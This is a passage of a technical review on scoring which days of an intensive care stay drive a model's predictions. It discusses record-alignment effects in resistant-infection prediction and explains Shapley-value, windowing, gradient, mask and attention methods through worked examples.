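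The two profiles are similar, although no calendar day is special in the invented cohort. The same two percentages apply throughout, and only the number of patients changes. The numbers were made up to suit the argument, so they show a possible explanation for the published scores, not what happened in the study. They also give day 1 too high a score and do not reproduce the bump on day 11.

Some evidence also counts against the explanation. In the 2025 study, Escudero-Arnanz and colleagues used seven-day records because that length matched the typical stay of patients without resistance and the median time to the first resistant culture. In the invented cohort, more than half of the records have ended by day 3. If the real records are mostly longer, fewer of them end on days 2 and 3, and either the effect of the last column would have to be stronger or something else would have to contribute.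 A median of about a week is also slightly hard to reconcile with the 72-hour explanation, though both could be true if a large minority of the cultures came early.

The idea fits better at the other end of the record. Every record that would have run past day 14 has day 14 as its last column, so the score there could be raised without a clinical reason. If its position explains the raised score, extending the records to 21 days would mostly move that score to day 21 without improving the predictions. That would agree with the researchers' finding that longer records were unnecessary.

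Day 14 also mixes two kinds of prediction. A patient whose resistant culture comes on day 20 counts as positive, but the record stops on day 14, so the model has to forecast the result six days ahead. For a patient whose result comes on day 14, the last column covers the day of the result, so the evidence may already be in the record.

### Checks that would separate the explanations

The researchers could settle much of this with the data they have. The easiest step is to score each day only among the patients present that day. In the invented cohort, the added errors are then 2.9 per cent of patients on day 1, 6.7 on day 2, 9.7 on day 3, 7.4 on day 4, between 3 and 5 from day 5 to day 13, and 20 on day 14. Day 14 therefore replaces day 3 as the highest-scoring day. This does not remove the effect of the last column, because day 3 is the last column for 43 per cent of the patients present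 that day, while day 14 is the last column for all of those present.

Numbering the days back from the end of each record isolates that effect. In the invented cohort, the last column would score 20 per cent and every earlier one 2 per cent. But if day 3 mattered in its own right, this alignment would spread its effect over several columns, because day 3 is the last day for one patient and the eleventh from the end for another. The alignment is therefore useful here only as a diagnostic test.

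Stratifying by length of stay means computing separate scores for records of three days, four days and so on. If only a day's position relative to the end of the record matters, day 3 scores 20 per cent among the three-day records and 2 per cent among the four-day records. If day 3 has its own importance, it should stand out in both groups. But positive and negative records of the same length still end for different reasons, so this check can't remove the influence of the outcome on the record.

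Fixing the prediction time can show whether the peak in the scores depends on when the prediction is made or on a particular day of the stay. The researchers would take every patient still in the unit at the end of day 4 without a resistant result, and train a model on days 1 to 4 to predict whether one will follow. They would then do the same at the end of days 5, 6 and 7 and compare the scores. If the peak moves from day 4 to day 5 and then to day 6, it depends on the prediction time. If it stays on day 3, something about that day probably matters, such as the return of the admission swabs. It would be wise to repeat the analysis without the patients whose decisive sample was already in the laboratory at the prediction time.

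This last check takes the most work, because the published model was trained on records that stop at the outcome and would need retraining. It is also the only one of the four that matches conditions on the ward, where nobody knows on day 4 how much longer the record will be. The later groups would be smaller and probably sicker, so a change in the scores between day 4 and day 7 could also come from differences between the groups. Comparing the same long-stay patients at several prediction times would help separate the effect of timing from those differences.

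### The group's later models

Martínez-Agüero and colleagues named a daily risk score as a goal for later work. Escudero-Arnanz and colleagues used the GRU with daily outputs to produce one for 3,502 patients from the unit, 548 of them positive. The plain network reached an average AUROC of 0.741 over the 14 days, and adding an attention layer raised it to 0.783. As the stay went on, the model correctly identified a larger share of positive patients but a smaller share of negative ones. The researchers attributed this to the growing amount of data on each patient and to the infections and worsening health that come with long stays.

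The labels may have contributed, because they switch from 0 to 1 when the laboratory identifies the germ and then stay at 1 for up to 14 days. The positive patients on day 10 therefore include some whose result arrived on day 4. Isolation and new antibiotics may already have changed these patients' records, and recognising them is easier than predicting a new case. A fairer test of early warning would drop each patient from the evaluation after the first resistant result.

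The explanations in this study mostly concern the patient's earlier cultures. Both the attention weights and IT-SHAP, a method that scores each day's prediction separately, gave weight to *Staphylococcus* and *Pseudomonas* cultures without multidrug resistance in the first days. The researchers recommend isolating patients who arrive with such a culture. This recommendation applies to a kind of patient rather than a calendar day, and it also rests on associations in the model.

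The patient-similarity study shows more clearly how the shape of a record can reveal the outcome. Escudero-Arnanz and colleagues compared whole records with one another and reached an AUROC of about 0.81. Each record has seven columns, with zeros for days without data. The last column is the day of the culture for positive patients, while the first column is the day of admission for the others. So if a patient has three days of data, the four empty columns come before those days for a positive patient and after them for a negative one. One row counts the other patients in the unit, which will seldom be zero on a real day. For short records, the position of the zeros could therefore be enough to tell the two groups apart.

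This may have affected the findings. In a small network of 24 patients, one cluster consisted mainly of people who became positive within 48 hours of admission. They were about 70 years old on average and in deteriorating health. This grouping makes clinical sense, but their records would also have been mostly zeros. In the full training set of 842 patients, one cluster was 95 per cent positive. Day scores from such records would be hard to trust, since a model could use the first and last columns only to check whether they are empty.

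The graph network is the most direct test of whether the early days stand out again. In *Explainable Spatio-Temporal GCNNs for Irregular Multivariate Time Series*, Escudero-Arnanz, Soguero-Ruiz and Marques (2025) represented each patient as a network of 1,120 points, one for each of 80 variables on each of 14 days, and linked the points that behave alike. The model makes one prediction per stay. It reached an AUROC of 0.810 and an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.550, compared with 0.794 and 0.491 for Mamba, a recent sequence model, on the same data.

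The researchers explained this network in several ways. First they used the weights of its last layer to pick the 56 most influential points for each patient, and counted how often each point came up. These points lay mainly in the first 24 hours for positive patients and mostly in the first four days for the others. Then they applied GNNExplainer, a method for finding the inputs a trained graph network depends on. For positive patients it highlighted antibiotics during the last three of the 14 days.

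So two explanations of the same network highlight opposite ends of the stay, and for positive patients neither singles out days 2 and 3. The head of the intensive care unit found GNNExplainer's antibiotic patterns clinically coherent but noted the absence of ventilation, transfusions and organ failure, which the first method had identified. This judgement of plausibility can't show which days the network uses. Days after a patient's stay ended are again filled with zeros. Every patient has a first day, which may partly explain why it appears often in the counts, and for many patients the last three columns may show little more than that the stay was over.

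In a third analysis, the researchers fed the network artificial records in which a single cell was 1 and everything else was 0. Some variables had their largest effect in the first 48 hours and others later, but most cells had almost no effect. These records resemble real patients less than any record the usual removal rules produce, so the results show more about the network's internal structure than about how it makes predictions for real patients.

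The later studies support the general finding that early data, antibiotics and previous cultures help to predict resistance in this unit. They do not confirm the peak on days 2 and 3, because they use different scoring methods and variables, and sometimes align the records differently. They also all use data from the same hospital over largely the same years. *Explainable Temporal Inference for Irregular Multivariate Time Series* (Escudero-Arnanz, Soguero-Ruiz and colleagues, 2025) added a public dataset, HiRID, on which its daily model reached an AUROC of 0.997. But the outcome in that dataset was circulatory failure, so the timing of resistance has still not been tested in a second hospital.

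## Scoring one patient's days with Shapley values

The published day scores from Fuenlabrada describe many stays at once. To explain the prediction for a single patient, researchers often use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. The days in a hospital record can be the players, and the proceeds are the difference between the risk the model predicts from the whole record and the risk it predicts with every day's data removed.

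### A three-day example

The calculation needs a prediction for every combination of known and unknown days, with a removal rule to fill in the unknown ones. Suppose a patient has been in hospital for three days and the model gives these results:

| Known days | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.30 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.30 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.40 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.40 |
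| All three | 0.60 |

The researcher reveals the days one at a time and credits each day with the change in predicted risk that follows. In calendar order, the risk rises from 0.10 to 0.15, then 0.30, then 0.60, so day 1 gets 0.05, day 2 gets 0.15 and day 3 gets 0.30. In reverse order, it rises from 0.10 to 0.30, then 0.40, then 0.60, so day 1, revealed last, gets 0.20. A day's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

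| Order | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.117 | 0.142 | 0.242 |

Every row adds up to 0.50, the full distance from 0.10 to 0.60, so the averages do too, apart from rounding. As a formula, the Shapley value of day $i$ is

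$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ days, $S$ is any set of days that leaves out day $i$, $|S|$ is the number of days in it, and $v(S)$ is the predicted risk when only those days are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the days in $S$ come before day $i$. For day 1 the formula gives 0.05/3 + 0.10/6 + 0.10/6 + 0.20/3, which is 0.117 again.

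Removing one day at a time from the full record gives different scores: 0.20 for day 1, 0.20 for day 2 and 0.30 for day 3. They add up to 0.70, although the risk rose by only 0.50. The excess arises because some days reinforce each other. On their own, the three days add 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, or 0.35 in total. Days 1 and 2 together add a further 0.05, days 1 and 3 another 0.05, and the combination of all three another 0.05. Removing a day also removes the effect of every combination it belongs to, so the removal scores count each pair's effect twice and the triple's effect three times. The Shapley value divides each of these effects equally among the days involved.

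The Shapley value is the only division that meets four conditions, which Hill, Hill and colleagues (2025) set out in *OrdShap*. The scores add up to the total. A day that never changes the prediction gets zero. Relabelling the days does not change their scores, so two days with interchangeable roles score the same. If a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its scores are the sums of theirs. These conditions make the value attractive, but equal sharing is still a convention, because nothing in the model or the patient shows that day 1 should get exactly half of what days 1 and 2 add together.

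### When two days carry the same warning

Suppose instead that a stay has two days and both show the same warning sign, for example because a dangerous blood test result from day 1 is also used to fill in a missing value on day 2. The model predicts 0.10 with neither day known and 0.60 with either or both. Removing either day alone doesn't change the prediction, so both get a removal score of zero. The Shapley value gives each day 0.25, because the day added first gets the whole 0.50 increase and each day comes first in half of the orders.

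This avoids the false impression that neither day matters, but it also lowers each day's score when a warning lasts several days. If five days carry the same warning, each gets 0.10, and a decisive test on a single day will look five times as important as any of them. Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues (2022) describe the same problem in *WindowSHAP*, where they note that when neighbouring hours depend strongly on one another, the method spreads their joint contribution over many small values.

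The scores also depend on whether the replacement for an unknown day has to fit the known days. *DynSHAP* (2026) describes the replacement as conditional if it does and marginal if it doesn't. If the model uses only day 1's column, marginal replacement ignores the link between the days and gives day 1 the full 0.50. Conditional replacement gives day 2 half of that, because day 2's value reveals day 1's. A clinician could then see a high score on a day whose data the model never uses.

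### Many players, and how to have fewer

Exact Shapley values require at least one prediction for every combination of days. Three days require eight predictions, and 14 days require 16,384, which is feasible for a small model. The number is higher if the removal rule draws several replacements for each combination. For 48 hours scored separately, it is about 280 trillion. Researchers therefore often use KernelSHAP, which runs the model on a sample of the combinations and fits a weighted linear formula to the results. The formula's coefficients, one for each day or hour, approximate the Shapley values.

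The choice of players changes the scores as well as the amount of computation. Suppose the predicted risk rises by 0.30 only if the model is given all three of these cells: one particular cell from day 1 and two from day 3. With cells as players, each of the three gets 0.10, so day 1 totals 0.10 and day 3 totals 0.20. With whole days as players, each of the two days gets 0.15. Both calculations are correct, so anyone who publishes day scores should state which one they used.

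Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) adapted KernelSHAP to recurrent networks in *TimeSHAP*, which can score variables, time steps or single cells. It switches off a time step by replacing its whole column with background values, usually averages. To reduce the number of players in long sequences, it merges the earliest steps into a single player if their combined score is below a threshold, and scores only the later steps separately. Bento and colleagues tested it on a network that detects takeovers of bank accounts. In the sequences the network flagged, merging old events cut the length to 10 per cent of the original. The latest event contributed 41 per cent of the network's score on average.

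Old events may stay relevant longer in a hospital. A culture taken on admission can still matter two weeks later, and Nayebi and colleagues object that the earliest steps of a series are not always the least important. Merging can also hide opposing effects. If one day raises the prediction and another lowers it by nearly as much, the group's score may fall below the threshold, and neither day would appear on the timeline.

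Escudero-Arnanz and colleagues adapted TimeSHAP to the Fuenlabrada records, where stays differ in length and the model gives a probability for every day. Their version, IT-SHAP, explains each day's output separately and uses only the columns up to that day. For the prediction on day $t$ it builds altered records of the form

$$(X_{1:t} \odot M_{1:t})\,D_z + B_{1:t}\,(I - D_z)$$

$X_{1:t}$ holds the patient's first $t$ columns, and $B_{1:t}$ holds the background columns, usually averages. $D_z$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each day that stays and a 0 for each day that the background replaces, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The mask $M$ marks the cells that exist, and $\odot$ means cell-by-cell multiplication. If $t$ is 3 and only day 2 is switched off, the model receives the patient's own days 1 and 3 with an average day between them. The model still takes a table of 14 columns, but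 the mask limits the results to the days the patient spent in the unit.

Explaining each output separately keeps anything from Wednesday out of the explanation of Tuesday's prediction, so a clinician could have seen that explanation on Tuesday. The drawback is the number of day scores, which reaches 105 for a 14-day stay.

### Fixed, sliding and adaptive windows

Merging only the oldest steps is one way to reduce the number of players. Nayebi and colleagues merge neighbouring steps anywhere in the series into windows and compute a Shapley value for each variable in each window. *DynSurvX* (2026) uses the same principle for survival predictions. WindowSHAP comes in three versions:

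- The fixed version cuts the timeline into equal windows. With five-hour windows, a 48-hour record has ten, the last of them only three hours long.
- The sliding version moves one window along the series in steps. At each position it compares the data inside the window with everything outside it, and an hour's score is the average over all the windows that contain it. This softens the effect of arbitrary boundaries, but since each position is a separate calculation, the final scores need not add up to the prediction.
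- The adaptive version starts with the whole series as one window. It halves any window whose score exceeds a threshold, and repeats this until no score does or the number of windows reaches a limit.

The researchers tested all three on recurrent networks trained on clinical data. One network used 120 hourly values of 62 variables from 900 patients with brain injuries to predict how well they would function six months later. Another used readings taken every ten seconds from 25 such patients to predict a dangerous rise in pressure inside the skull. A third used the first 48 hours of intensive care records in MIMIC-III to predict death in the next 48 hours.

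For the 120-hour records, KernelSHAP took about 104 seconds and 90 gigabytes of memory. Merging every ten hours into one window cut the computing time by 80 per cent, to roughly 20 seconds.

The gain in quality was less consistent. The researchers altered the time points with the highest scores in 50 cases from each dataset and measured how much the model's error grew. With the pressure data, the error grew more than twice as much for WindowSHAP as for the older methods. With the 120-hour records, WindowSHAP and TimeSHAP did about equally well. With MIMIC-III, KernelSHAP was slightly ahead on one of the two tests.

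For one MIMIC-III patient, the adaptive version divided the heart-rate series into two halves. The first half, when the heart rate was slower, lowered the predicted risk of death, and the second half, when it was faster, raised it. KernelSHAP instead scattered positive and negative scores over individual hours. Nayebi and colleagues consider the two-part explanation more rational. It is easier to read, but their view is a judgement of plausibility.

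They also see it as an advantage that opposite scores within a window cancel out, because they take this to mean the window is unimportant. That is reasonable if the scores are mostly estimation error. But if a patient got worse in the morning and recovered in the afternoon, the day's score could be near zero even though both changes affected the prediction. The adaptive version would then miss them too, because it never splits a window with a score near zero.

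### Choosing the windows

*An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) examines whether elaborate windows are worth the trouble. The researchers compared eight ways of cutting a series into segments, using four kinds of classifier and five datasets. Seven look for points where the data change, and the eighth makes all the segments equally long. The researchers conclude that the number of segments affects the quality of the explanation more than the method of choosing them, and that equal-length segments usually do as well as the alternatives or better.

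There were exceptions. With a neural network that classified stars by their changing brightness, three of the methods produced very uneven segments and did better than the rest under one test of the scores but worse under another. The five datasets contained gestures, eye movements, starlight and a weightlifting exercise, not hospital records. All were recorded at regular intervals, without the gaps of a patient's chart. The paper also focuses on the methods and gives little guidance on how many segments to use.

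When windows differ in length, each window's score needs to be divided by its length. A three-day window that scores 0.12 has a higher total than a one-day window that scores 0.08, but it scores only 0.04 per day. Papadeas and colleagues found that this division nearly always improved their results when segments differed in length, and made practically no difference when segments were equal.

*GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) found that equal windows lost their advantage over segments that follow changes in the data when related variables were grouped. Using data from an electricity transformer, Kim and Park masked the highest-scoring cells step by step and measured how much the model's error grew, so a higher figure is better. With related variables grouped, the segments reached 25.86 and the same number of equal windows reached 23.25. With each variable on its own, the equal windows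 did better, with 20.79 to 18.15. A day score groups all the variables, so segments that follow the data might help there too, but this comparison covers only one dataset.

Kim and Park also checked how much the scores depend on the background data that replace the parts left out. They took one case from each of four datasets and changed the background ten times. WindowSHAP's scores stayed relatively stable, TimeSHAP's stability varied between datasets, and KernelSHAP's scores changed the most.

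The evidence favours starting with equal 24-hour windows that follow the ward's routine. Escudero-Arnanz and colleagues, for example, count days from 8 a.m. to 8 a.m. because the unit organises its work that way. Unlike adaptive windows, equal windows also keep "one day" the same length for every patient. Stays of up to about two weeks have few enough days to calculate the Shapley values exactly, without sampling error.

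Since the number of windows seems to matter more than their exact boundaries, the researcher should repeat the calculation with half-days and with pairs of days. If day 3 scores highest among single days and days 3 and 4 score highest among pairs, the finding is fairly robust. If a high score disappears when the windows change, it is safer to report only the longer period. Hourly windows are worth computing mainly within a day that already stands out, or within one that a clinician knows was eventful despite a score near zero. It is best to set these rules before looking at the scores, because otherwise the researcher may choose windows that confirm what somebody expected.

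### Separating what happened from when

All these methods leave the record in its original order, so a score mixes the effect of an event with the effect of its timing. Hill and colleagues designed OrdShap to separate the two effects in models that process a stay as a sequence of codes, one for each test, drug or infusion. The method places a code at each position in turn, shuffles the other codes and computes the code's Shapley value at that position. The average of these values is the code's value score, and the slope of the straight line that best fits them across positions is its position score.

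Suppose a code contributes 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08 at positions 1 to 4. Its value score is 0.05, and its position score is 0.02 for each step towards the end. But a straight line cannot describe every pattern. A code that contributes 0.08 at positions 1 and 4 and 0.02 at positions 2 and 3 has the same value score but a position score of zero, even though its timing matters.

The researchers tested the method on transformers trained with MIMIC-III and with eICU, a database of more than 200,000 intensive care stays in the United States. For each database, one model predicted death and another predicted whether the stay would last at least three days. The sequences covered only the first 12 hours and at most 150 codes, so "late" means late in those hours, not late in the stay. The researchers removed the numbers from the codes to keep the vocabulary small, so "value" means that a glucose test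 took place, not that the glucose was high.

To check the position scores, they took 200 test cases for each model and moved the codes with the largest scores towards the beginning or the end, as the sign indicated. They then measured the average probability that the model still gave to its original prediction. The improvement over other methods was clear for eICU and modest for MIMIC-III:

| Model | Order from OrdShap | Best other method | Random scores |
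|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, death | 0.963 | 0.792 | 0.781 |
| eICU, long stay | 0.885 | 0.783 | 0.761 |
| MIMIC-III, death | 0.808 | 0.783 | 0.783 |
| MIMIC-III, long stay | 0.809 | 0.764 | 0.752 |

The test favors OrdShap because the other methods were not designed to show which direction a code should move. Most of them did about as well as random scores. The results still show that these models are sensitive to order and that OrdShap can find the codes responsible.

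The value scores made much less difference. Hill and colleagues kept or masked the highest-scoring codes, shuffled the sequence and counted how often the model's prediction stayed the same. OrdShap had the best result in all eight comparisons on hospital data, but seven of the margins were smaller than the standard errors. It was also slower than KernelSHAP, which took less than one second per patient. OrdShap's fast version took 5 to 29 seconds, and the version that scores every position took 9 to 41 minutes.

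One patient's case illustrates what the separation can add. The model predicted a stay of less than three days, and KernelSHAP gave a bedside glucose test a high score. According to OrdShap, that score came mainly from the test's position in the last quarter of the sequence, and a later test pointed to a longer stay. The researchers find this plausible because the test is so common that it usually reveals little about a patient's condition. Potassium chloride, which treats a fairly minor deficiency, had a high value score in favour of a short stay, but its position had kept its KernelSHAP score low.

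A doctor who saw only the ordinary score might have looked for something alarming about the patient's glucose. Knowing that the timing mattered, the doctor could instead ask, for example, why staff were still testing at that point. Knowing this doesn't explain the testing, and one patient cannot show how often ordinary scores mislead in this way.

### Are reordered records meaningful?

Many shuffled records could never occur. An antibiotic for a resistant germ may come before the culture that found the germ, or a patient may come off a ventilator before going on it. The model's response to such records may reveal little about how it handles real patients, as with the impossible records that removal rules produce. TIME's test of order, which shuffles the hours within a window, has the same weakness, but it moves values less far in time and keeps each variable in its own row.

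Hill and colleagues describe an extension for codes that belong to the same visit or occur at irregular times. It treats all positions within a group as one position and averages over them. This gives a more sensible measure of "later", but the calculation still uses every possible order of the codes, including orders that create impossible records by moving a code from one visit to another.

Reordering events is harmless when their recorded order is arbitrary, as when a nurse enters three measurements at the same minute. If swapping them changes the prediction, the model has a fault. Shuffling is also a fair way to test how wrong timestamps would affect a model. The results are hardest to interpret when they are used as evidence that an event would have meant something different on another day, because changing the date of a code leaves the patient's illness, the staff's reasons for ordering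 the test and everything that followed from it at their original times.

A more cautious method would allow only orders that are possible in care, with the culture before its result and the ventilator's start before its end. Another option is to move an event only to times at which it happened to similar patients. *GRAIL* (2026) applies a similar restriction when removing data, filling the gaps with values from a generative model so that the altered series stays realistic. Restricting the orders would make the position scores more relevant to real patients, but the calculation would lose the simple mathematical form that Hill and colleagues use.

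### Averaging the scores of many patients

The choice between signed and absolute scores can change the whole ranking of the days when a researcher averages patient scores into a cohort score. In this invented cohort, the baseline prediction is 20 per cent and the day scores are in percentage points:

| Patient | Predicted risk | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | +4 | +12 | +9 |
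| B | 41% | +4 | +10 | +7 |
| C | 11% | +4 | −11 | −2 |
| D | 11% | +4 | −11 | −2 |
| Signed average | | +4 | 0 | +3 |
| Absolute average | | 4 | 11 | 5 |

The signed average ranks day 1 first and day 2 last, and the absolute average does the opposite. Day 2 best separates high-risk from low-risk patients, while day 1 doesn't separate them at all because it raises every prediction by the same amount.

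Another limitation of signed averages is that they add up to zero across all the days if the baseline is the average prediction for the same patients, however strongly the model uses the record. A positive average on one day then always comes with a negative average on another.

Absolute averages have a different weakness, because estimation errors no longer cancel. Suppose a day contributes nothing to any prediction, but the sampling in KernelSHAP adds a normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points. The day's absolute average will still be about 1.6 points. Calculating the values exactly removes this problem, and sampling more combinations reduces it.

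How a test treats negative scores can even affect which explanation method looks best. One of the two tests in the segmentation study ranks time points by the absolute value of their scores, while the other ignores any score that is zero or negative. Patient C's day 2 has a negative score, so the second test would leave it out even though the first would rank it highest.

Showing the signed averages separately for each group is usually more informative. Patients A and B have averages of +4, +11 and +8, and patients C and D have +4, −11 and −2, which makes the role of day 2 obvious. Escudero-Arnanz and colleagues did something similar with IT-SHAP. Their map for all patients shows that earlier cultures without multidrug resistance matter. The map for patients who never had a resistant culture also shows that findings of less dangerous germs, liver failure and the failure of several organs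 helped the model classify them as negative.

They grouped the patients by outcome, which is useful for studying the model afterwards. A current patient's outcome isn't known yet, so to compare that patient with earlier ones, it would be better to group the earlier patients by predicted risk and by how many days they had been in the unit when the model made the prediction.

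## Scoring days with gradients, masks and attention weights

Shapley values work with any model, but they require many predictions. With a neural network, researchers can avoid much of that work by using the network's internal calculations. They can measure how the output responds to small changes in the inputs, fit a mask that shows which cells the prediction depends on, or read the attention weights that some networks compute while making a prediction.

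### Integrated gradients

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. It can be misleading on its own. Suppose the predicted risk rises with lactate, a blood marker of shock, up to a value of 4 and then levels off. For a patient with a lactate of 8, the gradient is zero because a small change in lactate doesn't change the prediction, even though the high lactate is the reason the prediction is high.

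Sundararajan and colleagues solve this problem by following a straight path from a reference record $x'$, their baseline input, to the patient's record $x$ and collecting the gradients along the way. For variable $d$ on day $t$, the integrated gradient is

$$a_{t,d} = (x_{t,d} - x'_{t,d}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_{t,d}}\,d\alpha$$

At $\alpha = 0.5$, every cell is halfway between its reference value and the patient's value. A cell's score is its difference from the reference value multiplied by its average gradient along the path. The day score is again the sum of the column, $\sum_d a_{t,d}$.

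In practice, a computer averages the gradients at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 points, but up to 1,000 for a recurrent translation network. They recommend checking that the sum of the scores equals the difference between the two predictions, and using more points if the sum is off.

The choice of reference can change which day ranks first. Suppose a model predicts a risk of $2x_2(1 + x_1)$ per cent, where $x_1$ is the patient's lactate on day 1 and $x_2$ is the lactate on day 2. A patient with a lactate of 5 on day 1 and 2 on day 2 has a predicted risk of 24 per cent.

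| Reference lactate on both days | Predicted risk for the reference | Day 1 score | Day 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10 | 14 |
| 1 | 4% | 12 | 8 |

With a reference of 1, the gradient for day 1 is $2x_2$, which averages 3 as $x_2$ goes from 1 to 2. Day 1's lactate is 4 above the reference, so its score is 12. The gradient for day 2 is $2(1 + x_1)$, which averages 8. Day 2's lactate is 1 above the reference, so its score is 8. With a reference of 0, day 2 ranks first, although the model and the patient are the same.

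Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that carries no signal and has a predicted value near zero, such as a black image. Hospital records have no obvious equivalent. No living patient has a lactate of zero. If the researchers have rescaled every variable to a mean of zero, a record of zeros describes an average patient, whose predicted risk may be well above zero. An average reference is suitable for explaining why this patient's risk differs from that of others in the unit. To explain why it differs from that of a patient who is recovering well, the researchers would need a typical record of such a patient.

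The straight path is also partly a convention. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to the original claims that the method is unique. They give four sets of conditions that identify it uniquely within a class of methods. But Shapley values also follow from reasonable conditions, and the two methods can disagree. For a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a reference of zero for both, integrated gradients give all the credit to the input of 1, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

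### Scoring the time step first

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, tested integrated gradients and other methods on 70 artificial datasets. Most had 50 variables and 50 time steps, and the researchers knew which cells contained the signal. The methods often found the right time steps but highlighted almost every variable in them. This is less of a problem for day scores, which combine the variables. More worryingly, for an LSTM, masking the highest-scoring cells hurt accuracy about as much as masking cells ranked at random.

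To separate the two dimensions, Ismail and colleagues developed temporal saliency rescaling. It works on top of another scoring method:

1. Compute a map of cell scores for the intact record.
2. Set all of one day's values to zero, compute the map again and add up the absolute changes in all its cells. The total is the day's time score.
3. On days with a time score above a chosen threshold, blank the variables one at a time and add up the changes in the same way.
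4. Multiply each variable's score by the time score.

If $R_{s,d}(x)$ is the score of variable $d$ on day $s$, and $x^{(t)}$ is the record with day $t$ set to zero, the time score is

$$\Delta_t = \sum_{s,d} \left| R_{s,d}(x) - R_{s,d}(x^{(t)}) \right|$$

With a convolutional network, which processes short stretches of the series at a time, adding this procedure to plain gradients made them better at finding the right cells. The area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.331 to 0.399 on one dataset and from 0.225 to 0.335 on another, though these scores are still low.

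A researcher who wants only day scores can stop after the second step. For a 14-day stay, the first two steps take 15 maps. Scoring 56 variables on every day could take another 784.

The time score measures how much the explanation changes, not how much the prediction changes. Suppose the model adds up its inputs with fixed weights and the researcher uses plain gradients for the map. The gradients are the same for every record, so every day gets a time score of zero, no matter how much the model relies on it. Integrated gradients would avoid this failure. Islam and Fox (2024), in *WinTSR*, later developed a windowed version of the scoring method that accounts for dependencies among past time steps.

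### Dynamask and values that stay abnormal

Dynamask, the method behind the Fuenlabrada mask, comes from Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*. It gives each cell a mask value $m_{t,d}$ between 0 and 1 and replaces the cell's contents with

$$m_{t,d}\,x_{t,d} + (1 - m_{t,d})\,\mu_{t,d}$$

Here $\mu_{t,d}$ is a moving average of the same variable around day $t$. A mask value of 1 keeps the patient's value, and a mask value of 0 replaces it with the average. The computer starts with 0.5 everywhere and adjusts the mask, typically 1,000 times, to minimise

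$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda_a \times \text{size penalty} + \lambda_c \sum_{t,d} |m_{t+1,d} - m_{t,d}|$$

The prediction error is the difference between the model's output for the altered record and for the original one. For the size penalty, the researcher chooses what share of the cells to highlight, say 10 per cent. The penalty is zero only if exactly that share of the mask values are 1 and the rest are 0. The researcher can try several shares and keep the smallest one that gives a small enough prediction error. The last term penalises abrupt changes in the mask values from one day to the next, and $\lambda_a$ and $\lambda_c$ set the strength of the penalties. Averaging the mask values in a column gives an unsigned score for that day.

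Replacing a value with its own moving average has an awkward consequence when the value stays abnormal. In this example, the average covers the current day and up to two earlier days:

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure | 120 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Moving average | 120 | 100 | 93 | 80 | 80 |

On days 4 and 5, the replacement equals the patient's value, so the mask values for those cells don't affect the prediction. When only a small share of cells is highlighted, the size penalty tends to push these mask values towards zero. Day 5 can therefore get a low score even if the model would predict a much lower risk with a normal blood pressure that day. The method is better at finding changes in a value than values that stay dangerous.

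This affects the Fuenlabrada mask, for which Martínez-Agüero and colleagues also averaged only current and earlier days. A patient on a ventilator every day has a 1 for each day, so replacing any day with the average changes nothing. The high scores for ventilation therefore probably come from patients who went on or off the ventilator during the stay. Day 1 has no earlier days to average, so if the researchers averaged whatever days were available, they replaced day 1 with itself, and its scores carry little information.

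Crabbé and van der Schaar tested Dynamask on simulated data in which exactly one of three variables mattered at each time step. It marked 32 per cent of the cells as important, close to the correct third, while integrated gradients marked 87 per cent. They also tested it on a GRU that predicts death from 48 hours of MIMIC-III data. Replacing the most important cells with each variable's average over time changed the predictions most when Dynamask chose the cells. This test favours Dynamask because its replacement is similar to the method's own and leaves a constantly abnormal value unchanged.

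### Attention weights in clinical models

A model computes attention weights as part of making its prediction, so they require almost no further calculation. An early clinical example is *RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016), a network designed to predict heart failure from a series of medical visits, with data covering about 264,000 patients and 14 million visits.

RETAIN first turns each visit $j$ into a list of numbers, $v_j$, using only the data from that visit. Two recurrent networks then process the visits from the latest to the earliest. One produces a weight $\alpha_j$ for each visit, and these weights add up to 1. The other produces $\beta_j$, a list of numbers between −1 and 1 that scales the entries of $v_j$. The prediction depends on the sum of $\alpha_j \beta_j \odot v_j$ over all visits. Variable $k$ in visit $j$ contributes

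$$\omega_{j,k} = \alpha_j\,W(\beta_j \odot e_k)\,x_{j,k}$$

where $x_{j,k}$ is the variable's value, $e_k$ is the list of numbers that represents the variable and $W$ holds the weights of the last layer.

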